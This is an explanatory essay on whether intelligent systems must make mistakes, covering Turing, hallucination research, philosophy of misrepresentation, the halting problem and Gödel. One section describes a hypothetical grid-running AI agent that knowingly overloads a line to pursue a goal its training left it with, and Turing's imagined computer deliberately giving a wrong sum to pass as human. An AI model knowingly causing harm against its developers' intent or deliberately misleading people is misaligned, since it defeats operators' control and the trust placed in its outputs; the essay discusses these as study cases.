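# Must an intelligent system make mistakes, and can its mistakes be foreseen?

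## The claim that intelligence brings mistakes

Fallibility is the capacity to be wrong. Whether a system can be intelligent and never make a mistake is a question as old as the field of artificial intelligence (AI). Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose 1936 paper founded the theory of computation, told the London Mathematical Society in February 1947 that it cannot. Discussions that start from his remark tend to conflate three claims: that any intelligent system, animal or machine, will make mistakes; that each system's mistakes will differ from those of other systems; and that designers cannot fully foresee the mistakes of what they build. Each claim needs its own argument, and all three need a clearer definition of a mistake than everyday speech supplies.

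### Turing's remark in its setting

Most of Turing's 1947 lecture was about the Automatic Computing Engine, an electronic computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory in London. Near the end, he asked whether such a machine could ever do more than its users had thought out for it. *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland, prints this passage in full. Turing imagined a machine that altered its own instructions as it ran, and compared it to a pupil who learns much from his master and then adds much more by his own work. He then raised an objection to his own view. Logicians had shown that for certain formal systems no machine can sort every formula correctly into the provable and the unprovable. A machine built for that job must sometimes give no answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and, according to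 the objection, eventually reach a decision.

Turing replied by asking for fair play for the machine. It gives no answer on the hard formulas because its builders required it never to be wrong. If they let it answer anyway, it would sometimes be wrong, as a mathematician is when trying out a new technique. People forgive the mathematician and give him another chance. Turing concluded, in an often-quoted sentence, that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He added that several theorems come close to showing this, but that they leave open how much intelligence a machine might show if it "makes no pretence at infallibility".

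The remark is about requiring a machine never to answer wrongly. A machine held to that requirement will sometimes give no answer, and Turing thought this was not a fair test of its intelligence. It doesn't follow that a machine free of the requirement will make mistakes, let alone that making them would make it more intelligent.

At other times Turing made a stronger claim. In his 1945 design report for the same computer, he wrote that a machine might display intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes", and he expected such a machine to play very good chess. Copeland suggests that he was thinking of heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb that usually work but are not guaranteed to. Turing knew this method well from his wartime codebreaking machines. Around 1951 he called the danger of mistakes an "unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to hit on an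 entirely new method. His only evidence was that the most reliable people do not usually find really new methods. This is weak evidence, because the pattern could be due to cautious temperaments and have little to do with intelligence.

A weaker reading, that intelligence is compatible with mistakes, is far easier to defend than the claim that intelligence brings them. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) treats permission to make mistakes as one of the design concepts behind a chess experiment in Turing's 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", where a player has to tell whether the opponent is a person or a mechanical procedure. A chess player can make imperfect moves and still be competent, or even win.

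The 1948 report also contains the best illustration of the stronger idea. Turing tells how the mathematician Gauss, as a boy, was asked by his teacher to add 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54. Gauss saw that the numbers rise by a steady 3. There are fourteen of them and they average 34.5, so he could write down the total, 483, at once. Suppose the teacher then sets six more sums. The first five are also steady series, but the sixth is 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199. Its numbers rise by 11, except that the ninth is 112 instead of 111. A quick child who takes the series as steady multiplies seventeen numbers by their supposed average of 111 and gets 1,887. The right answer is 1,888, which a duller child gets by adding the numbers one by one.

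The shortcut is fast because the quick child doesn't look at every number, and it led to an error for the same reason. Checking that seventeen numbers are evenly spaced takes sixteen subtractions, and adding them up takes sixteen additions, so a child who checks everything saves no work. But the example shows only that the method can go wrong, and whether it does depends on which sums the child is given. Had the teacher's sixth series been evenly spaced like the others, the quick child would have made no mistakes.

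### A machine that works as built and is wrong

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing discussed the complaint that machines, unlike people, cannot make mistakes. He thought it confused two kinds of mistake. An *error of functioning* happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An *error of conclusion* happens when the machine works as designed but its output, once someone gives it a meaning, is false.

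The imaginary computer in Turing's 1936 paper, which others soon named the Turing machine, makes the difference easy to see. It has an endless tape divided into squares and a scanner that reads one square at a time. The scanner can print a symbol, erase one, move one square left or right, and switch between a fixed number of internal states. A finite table specifies what it does for each combination of state and symbol. With a suitable table, a machine this simple can compute anything that a computer on the market can. One of Turing's examples has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, leaving a blank square between digits.

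This machine is a mathematical fiction, so nothing in it can break. Its tape alternates between 0 and 1, starting with 0. If someone reads the tape as answers to "is this number even?" for 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, every answer is right. If someone else reads the same tape as answers to "is this number prime?", the answer for 3 is wrong, even though nothing about the machine has changed.

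An error is an answer or action that fails a stated standard of correctness. In a sample conversation in Turing's 1950 paper, an imagined computer is asked to add 34957 and 70764. It pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* takes the slip to be deliberate on Turing's part, and Turing writes elsewhere in the paper that a machine trying to pass for human would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. The answer is an error by the standard of arithmetic but not by the standard of the game, in which the machine is trying to seem human.

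A count of errors can be wrong because the standard for judging answers is faulty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which tests systems on short factual questions, warns that an exact-match check may reject a valid answer only because it is missing from the list of accepted answers.

### Never wrong, silent, or honestly unsure

A system is *fallible* if it can err, even if it hasn't yet. It is *infallible on a domain* if it is never wrong on a specified set of questions, even if it errs on others. The four-state machine above is never wrong about which numbers are even, so infallibility on a domain is possible and can be trivial.

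Mistakes are even easier to avoid if a system may *abstain*, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim when it is free to abstain on any input. A system that abstains on everything meets that definition, though Turing objected in 1947 to avoiding error in this way. Any claim about unavoidable error therefore has to specify how many questions the system is expected to answer.

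Language models, the systems behind chatbots, often answer when they would do better to say they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare them to students who guess at hard exam questions, and attribute the guessing to training and grading that reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. This produces *hallucinations*, which OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines in its summary of the paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, as plausible but false statements generated by language models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, its model of August 2025, produces significantly fewer hallucinations but still produces some. In a talk on the paper, Santosh Vempala noted that a model that always said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

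Besides guessing wrong, a model can repeat a common human misconception with full confidence, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out.

A system is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives a hundred answers at 80 per cent confidence, about eighty will be correct and about twenty will be wrong. Calibration therefore does not prevent errors, but it lets users know how often to expect them. Someone who calls heads on every toss of a fair coin, and claims 50 per cent confidence each time, is perfectly calibrated and wrong half the time. Kalai and Vempala even proved, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that language models meeting a certain calibration condition must hallucinate about some facts whose truth the training data cannot settle. Their condition is a technical one for systems that generate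 text, and a model can report its confidence honestly without meeting it.

### Learning from examples, and then meeting something else

No one writes a table for a modern AI system the way someone did for the machine that prints 0 1 0 1. Developers start with a very large formula containing adjustable numbers, feed it an example, compare its output with the one they wanted, and adjust the numbers slightly to shrink the gap. They repeat this an enormous number of times. When people say that a *model* has learned from examples, they mean that its numbers have settled into values that fit the examples well. Those values determine the rule the model follows, so no person chose that rule directly.

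Turing's distinction still applies to such a model, because it runs on an ordinary computer. When it mislabels a photograph, it has usually done its arithmetic correctly. Turing anticipated this in 1950. His serious example of an error of conclusion was a machine that draws general conclusions from observed cases, a method he said must occasionally lead to wrong results.

In the 1948 story, the quick child's training examples are five series with even steps. Two rules fit them equally well: "add up the numbers" and "multiply the average of the first and last by how many there are". The rules give the same answers on all series of this kind, so no amount of success on them can distinguish the two, but they give different answers on the sixth series. Researchers call this situation *distribution shift*, meaning that the cases a system meets in use differ from those it learned on. A low error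 rate on the old cases is then weak evidence about the new ones.

According to *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of published classifications of AI risk, one of the main ways AI systems fail is by learning a skill in a fragile form that does not carry over to the complexity of the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example close to Turing's, in which accuracy on mathematics problems can drop significantly when irrelevant information is added to the question. The added information does not change the sum, so it should only mislead a system that relies on something other than the sum. This finding comes from earlier experiments, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often the newest models fail in this way.

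### Three claims that come apart

Under these definitions, the three claims from the beginning are independent of one another, and fairly simple machines are enough to show this.

A pocket calculator that displays ten digits has to round one third when showing it as a decimal, so its answer is slightly wrong. The error is unavoidable, but every calculator of that model rounds the same way, and the engineer could have listed the affected divisions in advance.

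The next example is two tax programs from rival firms. One mishandles leap years and the other mishandles refunds. Each has its own errors, but the manuals warn of them and a week's work would remove them.

If a million computers contain a chip with the same unnoticed flaw, they all produce the same wrong answers. The makers did not foresee the flaw, but a redesign removes it completely.

A theorem that every system of some kind must make mistakes gives no reason to think that two such systems will get different questions wrong. A developer's surprise at a failure also does not show that the failure was inevitable.

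The claim about foresight can also mean two things. A developer may know a system's *failure rate*, the share of cases in some population on which it errs, and still lack *case-level prediction*, which is knowing beforehand which case will go wrong. Similarly, a fire insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn next year without being able to name one of them. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) refers to case-level prediction, the harder task, when it describes a growing difficulty in anticipating "when and where exactly" a system will give a valid result. Even an accurate failure rate may not help a developer do that.

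### Mistakes and unwanted goals

Some failures by the designer's standard are not mistakes by the system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by what the system knows. In a *mistake*, the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would lead to it. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes an outage. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.

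In a variation on their example, the agent knows about the weak line but overloads it anyway, because its training has left it with the goal of keeping electricity cheap this week. The power still goes out. The grid's operators would call both outages errors, and by their standard they'd be right. But judged by each agent's own goal, only the agent in the original example made a mistake.

Mistakes and unwanted goals also call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the ways to prevent mistakes, and an agent that understood the grid better would not have damaged the line. The same understanding would help the agent with the unwanted goal pursue that goal more effectively.

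The line between mistakes and misalignment is less clear than the two grid agents suggest, because it depends largely on the word "knowingly", which the DeepMind paper uses very broadly. The paper includes biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct, and systems that training has taught to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good. Many people would call the second case a bad mistake, because the system is wrong about what is good, but under the paper's definition it is misalignment. Turing's imagined computer is a clearer case because it gives the wrong sum, 105621, on purpose, though an interrogator who saw only the answer could not tell whether the error was deliberate.

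## Does thinking require the possibility of being wrong?

To give a wrong sum on purpose, a machine must in some sense take a different sum to be right. Several twentieth-century philosophers argued that nothing can take anything to be right unless it is also able to be wrong. If they were correct, fallibility belongs to thinking itself, and better engineering will not remove it. The argument has four steps:

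1. To believe something is to be in a state that is either true or false.
2. Which of the two it is depends on how things are, and not on the state itself.
3. So the state could have been false.
4. So anyone who believes anything can be wrong.

Suppose a woman believes there is a coin in her pocket. Whether her belief is true depends on what is in the pocket, however confident she is. If the coin had slipped through a hole that morning, she would still have believed it was there, and she would have been wrong. The argument seems obvious in this example but is less convincing in others.

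### Being right and seeming right

The best-known defence of the idea that truth must be independent of the believer is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein imagines a person who keeps a diary of a private sensation. The diarist concentrates on the feeling, writes "S", and writes "S" again when the feeling seems to return. Nobody else can learn what "S" means. If "S" just means the sort of feeling the diarist is having when writing it, the later entry cannot be wrong, because "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct". Wittgenstein concludes that it then makes no sense to talk about "correct" at all.

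The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* takes the reasoning to be that a statement of fact needs one thing to give it its meaning and something else to make it true, though it warns that every reading of these passages is controversial. If the diarist relies on the present feeling for both, the diary entry states no fact and at best defines "S" again. On this reading, Wittgenstein is asking whether anything would count as misapplying the sign, and he would have no objection to a diarist who had a real standard and always met it. *Private Language* rejects the view, held by many readers, that he is complaining that memory is unreliable and the diarist might one day misapply the sign.

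The American philosopher Donald Davidson proposed a stronger requirement. Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, a collection that reprints his 1982 essay "Rational Animals", argues that a believer must also have the concept of belief, and so must understand that beliefs can be false. He uses surprise as evidence. When the woman empties her pocket and finds no coin, she might merely be startled, as an animal is by a loud noise. To be surprised, she has to notice that what she finds differs from what she believed, and that is a belief about a belief. Davidson thinks that having any belief requires having many others, and that nobody could have so many without being capable of such surprise. He adds that only creatures with language have the idea of a truth independent of what they believe.

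This leads Davidson to deny that animals make mistakes, even when they seem to. In an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and runs up a maple, and the dog barks up at the oak. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks whether the dog also thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which is the same tree, and finds no way to answer. In Davidson's view, the dog isn't wrong about the cat, because it has no beliefs.

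Davidson's addition is the weakest part of the case. He puts the word "argument" in quotation marks himself, and admits that he doesn't know how to show that language is the only way to acquire the idea of truth. The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that "concept of belief" can mean several things. Drawing on research on children and animals, she argues that the premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. The four-step argument doesn't need Davidson's addition anyway, since a dog might be able to make mistakes without being able to understand that they are mistakes.

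### The frog and the pellet

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, looked for the beginnings of error in things much simpler than people, starting with natural signs. Spots on the face mean measles, and expanding metal means a rise in temperature. Feser (2010) explains that such signs cannot misrepresent anything, because they stand for whatever causes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives Dretske's example of a doorbell. Where only visitors ring doorbells, a ring indicates a visitor. If squirrels start ringing them too, a ring no longer indicates a visitor, so the bell misrepresents nothing when a householder mistakes a squirrel's ring for a visitor's.

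A state therefore needs something more before it can be wrong, and "Misrepresentation", a 1986 paper by Dretske, proposes that it needs a function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump. In the same way, a state of an animal's brain may have the function of indicating food, because evolution or learning selected it for doing so. If the state occurs when there is no food, it misrepresents. Many philosophers also hold that a state that could not misrepresent would not represent. Suppose someone sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. If her mental sign for cats could never be misapplied, applying it to the paper would be correct too, and nothing would make it a sign for cats in particular.

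Dretske tested his proposal against the example of marine bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-free mud. An experimenter who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into water that kills them. Dretske saw that whether this is a mistake in nature, with no human observer needed to define it, depends on what the magnets are for. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, they misrepresented where it was, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly.

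His colleague and critic Jerry Fodor generalized the difficulty, which became known as the *disjunction problem*. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are mostly flies. If someone flicks a pellet past, the frog swallows that too. On the simplest causal theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. Flies and pellets both cause the state that makes the frog snap, so that state represents "fly or pellet", and the frog made no mistake about the pellet. On that theory the frog could never be wrong, because anything that caused the state would be part of what it represents.

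Although flies fed the frog's ancestors and pellets did not, Fodor thought that an appeal to evolved biological purpose "just doesn't help with the disjunction problem" (quoted in Shapiro, 1992, *Darwin and Disjunction*). He argued that if flies were the only small, dark, moving things in the ancestral pond, snapping at such things was exactly as useful as snapping at flies. Shapiro replies that a state solves a problem posed by natural selection only under some descriptions of what it represents, so evolutionary theory cannot treat the descriptions as interchangeable.

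A more common reply is that natural selection favours a trait because of particular effects. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this helps less with the frog, because frogs got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both the food and its appearance played a part. Karen Neander holds that the frog represented the pellet correctly, because its visual system can respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrition. On her view the frog can still err, as when a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Ruth Millikan holds that the frog misrepresented the pellet, because the frog benefits from the signal only if it corresponds to food. Daniel Dennett sees no harm in leaving the question unanswered in cases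 this simple.

The problem remains open. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post, reports that philosophers at Rutgers University take it as accepted wisdom that nobody ever solved it, but the post argues that there has been important progress. Dretske suggested that a creature must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing, so that no fixed list of nearer causes could stand in for that thing. Barry Loewer replied that the list becomes fixed at death, when learning stops. *Naturalizing Semantics* also concludes that the appeal to learning does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

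These philosophers all accept that an error needs a standard, but they disagree about whether the frog supplies it or people do when they describe the frog, much as a reader decides whether to treat a tape of alternating 0s and 1s as answers about even numbers or about primes. A person who mistakes a pellet for a fly and snatches at it can look again and say "oh, it's a pellet", which is good evidence of what she took it for. We have much less evidence of what a frog takes a pellet for, so the claim that beliefs are true or false is safest for creatures that can correct themselves.

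There may also be errors that nobody corrects. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, takes seriously the possibility that nothing in the world is coloured. If so, everyone's colour experiences are wrong in the same way every time. Theories on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it have trouble allowing for this, which she counts against them. Such an error would never produce the surprise that Davidson relied on.

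### Thoughts that cannot be false

"I am thinking" is true whenever anyone thinks it. In a universe without thinkers it would be false, but nobody there would be thinking it. So its content could have been false, but nobody could have had the thought and been wrong. The argument's third step leaves out this difference.

In arithmetic, by contrast, someone can hold a belief that could not have been false and still be capable of error about the subject. 17 is necessarily prime, but someone who believes this only because 17 looks like a prime may well believe the same of 91, which is 7 times 13.

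Philosophers disagree about how many thoughts are immune to error. René Descartes held that he could avoid error by confining his judgements to his immediate sensations, and many philosophers have thought that people cannot be mistaken about how things seem to them. Others, including Davidson, hold that even beliefs about one's own mind can be wrong. But even if some thoughts cannot be wrong, a thinker who has them can still make mistakes. Anyone who understands "I am thinking" has the idea of thinking and can apply it to others, so she might wrongly believe that a wax figure in a museum is thinking.

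A harder test is a being that knows everything and could not fail to. It believes that there is a coin in the pocket, but if the coin had fallen out, it would have believed that the pocket was empty. Nearly everything it believes could have been false, so the truth does not depend on its beliefs, and yet it cannot be wrong. A belief that could have been false is not always one that could have been false while someone held it. The woman's belief fits both descriptions, but the all-knowing being's fits only the first. The argument's last step therefore fails even if no such being exists, because the idea of one is not contradictory.

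A defender could reply that the being has no beliefs, because its states would be natural signs, varying with the facts as spots vary with measles. But this reply assumes that a state can be a belief only if it could be false, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

The argument can be repaired by adding the premise that thinkers learn about things through intermediaries that could mislead them. The woman has only a memory of putting the coin there and perhaps a weight against her leg, and both could be the same with the coin gone. The frog has only a pattern of light to go on. Every animal learns about distant things in this way, and so does every machine with a camera or a set of training examples. Anything that forms beliefs like this can be wrong about some of them. The conclusion covers every thinker anyone has met, but it depends on a fact about how physical things get information,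 which doesn't follow from the concept of thought alone.

### Possible errors and actual ones

The repaired argument shows only that thinkers can make mistakes, not that they ever do, just as a wine glass can be fragile and never break. If it implies anything about how often they are wrong, it is that they cannot be wrong most of the time. Davidson argues that errors get their content from a background of true belief. Someone who was wrong about nearly everything to do with coins, including what they are for and whether they fit in pockets, would not have beliefs about coins at all.

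Inferring "will err" from "can err" requires an assumption about probability. If each judgement has an independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in *n* judgements is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, this passes 99 per cent by the five-thousandth judgement. But *p* can shrink over time without reaching zero. A learner's chance of error might be 1/4 on the first judgement, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. Even though every judgement could be wrong, the chance that the learner never errs is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which never falls below one half.

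People sometimes reach the stronger conclusion through *fallibilism*, the view that few if any beliefs are beyond possible doubt. It says that people's reasons for their beliefs do not guarantee that those beliefs are true. A fallibilist can still know things because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, knowledge requires only that one is not in fact wrong. All of her beliefs could be true even if she were absolutely certain of none of them.

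Doubt can be reasonable even where error is impossible. A student may doubt a long proof whose conclusion could not have been false, and a mathematician who runs it through a proof checker, a program that verifies each step, may then doubt that the program is correct. Fallibilism therefore supports the claim that we cannot be certain a system will not fail, but not the claim that it will fail.

### Machines that never err

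Turing's sentence about infallible machines suggests a converse claim, that whatever never errs is not intelligent. Several examples seem at first to support it. A working pocket calculator is never wrong about sums of whole numbers that fit its display, and nobody thinks it clever. Chess endgame tables list the outcome with best play for every position with up to seven pieces. Programmers built them by working backwards from the final positions, and a table built correctly contains no wrong entries. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta solved checkers by proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their program Chinook cannot lose when it plays from that solution.

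Chinook's history is evidence against the converse, that the ability to err makes a system intelligent. Chinook lost a match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1992, long before checkers was solved. If the converse were true, Chinook would have had some intelligence then and none once it had learned to stop losing. Adding errors to an endgame table would also make the table more intelligent. Neither is believable, so the tables must lack something other than mistakes.

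The American philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of such a table in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagines a team of programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. A simple machine stores the list. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the user replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. In Block's view the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would reply sensibly to anything.

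Block attributes the machine's clever answers to its programmers, and infallibility plays no part in his explanation. If the machine produces a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it in the list. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence about his own mind. Block suggests that the machine lacks a certain richness of processing, which may have to do with learning and with applying general principles to problems. He admits that he cannot describe this richness much more precisely.

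The machine doesn't have to be right about everything, either. Block proposes that the programmers might write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. If Aunt Bertha thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the list will include her error, and the machine will give a wrong answer without being any more intelligent for it. The mistake would be hers or the programmers', just as the pun was.

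Philosophers who hold that only behaviour matters to whether something has a mind could insist that Block's machine is intelligent. But then a machine with a flawless list would be intelligent and never wrong, so the converse would be false. If Block is right instead, the machine is unintelligent because of how it produces its answers, which doesn't support the converse either.

Generalising, which means dealing with cases that nobody has already worked out for the system, is a matter of degree, and a system can do a little of it without ever being wrong. Block's list and the endgame tables cannot generalise. A calculator can, to a limited extent. It applies a rule instead of storing a list of sums, so it can correctly add two numbers that no one has ever added before. But its designers supplied the rule, and it cannot find another or detect when a different problem calls for one.

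Block's machine can do without generalising only because it is imaginary. A person typing 40 words a minute for an hour produces 2,400 words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ strings of that length. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in every 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ were a sensible conversation, the machine would have to store 10⁶⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A machine that anyone could build has to handle most of these conversations with rules that nobody has checked against each case.

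## Questions no program can always answer correctly

Some sets of questions are a worse problem than conversation, because no rule gives the right answer in every case. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church found the first examples in 1936. Programmers today usually give the version about whether a program will ever stop.

A program *halts* if it eventually finishes. A program that counts down from ten halts, but one that prints 0 forever does not. A third program might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Nobody knows whether that program halts, because nobody knows whether such a number exists. Running a program doesn't always show whether it halts, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day or run forever.

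### A program that does the opposite

In *An impossible program*, a letter to *The Computer Journal*, the British computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965) called the result folklore among programmers. He wrote that he had never seen a proof in print, though Turing had given him one in a railway carriage in 1953. The letter offered a short proof, and according to the blogger egdaylight, several readers disagreed with it.

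The argument relies on the fact that a program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input. It can even take its own text, as when a word-counting program counts the words in its own code. The usual form has five steps:

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. Given the text of any program and any input for it, the checker always finishes, and it correctly prints either "halts" or "runs forever".
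2. Use the checker to write a second program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text.
3. If the checker prints "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If the checker prints "halts", Contrary runs forever. If the checker prints "runs forever", Contrary halts. The checker is wrong either way.
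5. So the checker was not perfect. The same steps work against any checker, so no perfect one exists.

If a programmer adds the right answer about Contrary to the checker as a special case, the result is a new checker, which fails on the version of Contrary built from it. Even a single checker fails on infinitely many programs, because a programmer can pad Contrary with any number of lines that do nothing, and the checker fails on each padded version for the same reason.

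### Wrong or silent

An actual checker might not always answer. Given Contrary, it can print "halts" and be wrong, print "runs forever" and be wrong, or print neither and make no mistake. Turing wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that there are questions to which such a machine will either give a wrong answer or give none, however long it has to reply.

A checker could run each program for a million steps, print "halts" if the program stops in that time, and otherwise print "don't know". It would never be wrong. If it printed "runs forever" instead of "don't know", it would answer every question but be wrong about every program that halts after more than a million steps. Programmers can improve on both versions, but any checker will leave some questions unanswered or get some wrong. Other requirements can narrow the choice further, such as the consistency requirement behind a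 later result called the consistent reasoning paradox.

The theorem is about computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, and if it returns to an earlier state with no new input, it will repeat itself forever. In principle, a bigger computer could check for a repeat and decide every case. But Turing's 1950 paper puts the storage of the Manchester computer at about 165,000 binary digits, which allows about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, so even on that small machine a repeat might not occur within a human lifetime.

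### What Gödel proved

The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel had published a related result in 1931. A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check whether a text is a proof. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its denial. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove or disprove every statement of arithmetic.

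A slightly weaker version follows from the halting theorem. Suppose a formal system proved only truths, and settled every statement of the form "this program halts on this input". A program could then go through all possible proofs in order of length until it found a proof that the given program halts or a proof that it doesn't. That would be a perfect checker, which cannot exist, so the system must leave some of these statements unsettled. (This version is weaker because it assumes that the system proves only truths, whereas Gödel's theorem needs only consistency.)

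Gödel constructed a formula of arithmetic that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved the formula, the proof would make the formula false. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove it, so the formula is true. The system makes no mistake about the formula, because it gives no answer.

### Do mathematicians escape?

The British philosopher John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), that minds are not machines. A machine that produces theorems follows definite rules, so its theorems are those of some formal system. If that system is consistent, the machine cannot produce its own Gödel formula as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. An engineer may add the missing formula, but the result is a new machine with another formula it cannot produce. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in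 which his opponent first names a machine and Lucas then points to something it can't do.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by following any procedure they could know to be sound.

Turing had already replied to this kind of argument in 1950. He pointed out that people had asserted, without proof, that the human intellect is free of such limits. People often give wrong answers too, so they have little reason to be pleased when a machine gives one. He added that finding a question one machine gets wrong doesn't show that people are superior to all machines, because another machine may answer it correctly. Lucas has a fair answer to this last point, which is that he only needs to beat whichever machine somebody offers as a model of his mind,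 not every machine at once.

Human fallibility is harder for Lucas to deal with. Gödel's reasoning shows that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. Machines, like people, can reason about the limits of machines. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, describe how a program proved the halting theorem after they suggested some definitions and intermediate steps. To outdo the machine, Lucas must know that it is consistent. He admits that there is no absolute proof of this, and that at best we can say "the machine is consistent, provided we are".

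If the machine is supposed to model Lucas, he would have to know that his own mathematical beliefs contain no contradiction. Very good mathematicians have been wrong about this. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms of logic that he took to be true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that they led to a contradiction.

Machines, like people, can withdraw statements that turn out to contradict each other. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements provisionally and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas objects that such a machine still follows rules, so Gödel's method must work against it as well. That conclusion does not follow directly, because Gödel's theorem is about systems in which a proved statement stays proved.

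A machine that may make mistakes and correct them can eventually give the right verdict on whether any given program halts, which no machine can do if its first answer must be right. The machine prints "runs forever" as soon as it is given a program, then runs the program and changes the verdict to "halts" if the program stops. It makes many mistakes, but it changes each verdict at most once, and every verdict ends up right. This is consistent with the halting theorem because the machine never marks a verdict as final, and in general nobody can tell whether a verdict of "runs forever" will last. In 1947 Turing had argued that machines should be allowed to make mistakes because mathematicians are. This leaves Lucas and Penrose without a proof that minds are not machines, though it does not prove that minds are machines.

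### A truth designed to defeat every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) applies similar reasoning to chatbots. It treats a language model as a program that takes any text and always returns some text, and it assumes a *truth function* that assigns exactly one correct answer to each question. In the paper's sense, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is some question it gets wrong. Any wrong answer counts, whether or not it is plausible.

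Their proof starts with a list of models, in which each stage of a model's training counts as a separate entry, and a list of questions. They then choose a truth function so that the true answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the true answer to the second question differs from the second model's answer, and so on. Here is a small case with three models and three yes-or-no questions:

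| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | yes |
| Model B | yes | yes | no |
| Model C | no | no | no |
| True answer | no | no | yes |

The true answers are the opposite of A's answer to question 1, B's to question 2 and C's to question 3. This guarantees that each model is wrong at least once. Here A and C are each wrong once, and B is wrong three times. A fourth model that answered "no, no, yes" would get all three right, so we add a fourth question whose true answer is the opposite of the one it gives. If both lists go on forever in this way, every model on the list is wrong somewhere. Contrary made the checker wrong in much the same way, by doing the opposite of whatever the checker printed.

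Xu and colleagues also prove that a model can make infinitely many errors. If an answer can be any text, the true answer to the hundredth question can be defined to differ from the answers of all the first hundred models, and likewise for every other question. The first model is then wrong about every question, and the hundredth is wrong about every question from the hundredth on. This truth function is constructed for the proof and does not describe a real subject such as geography.

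The proof shows that no method of training produces a model that would be right whatever the truth was. For each model there is a truth function that it gets wrong on some question, and this function may differ from model to model. But if a program can compute a given truth function, that program is right about every question. The halting theorem is stronger in this respect, because it gives one fixed set of questions and shows that no program can answer all of them correctly.

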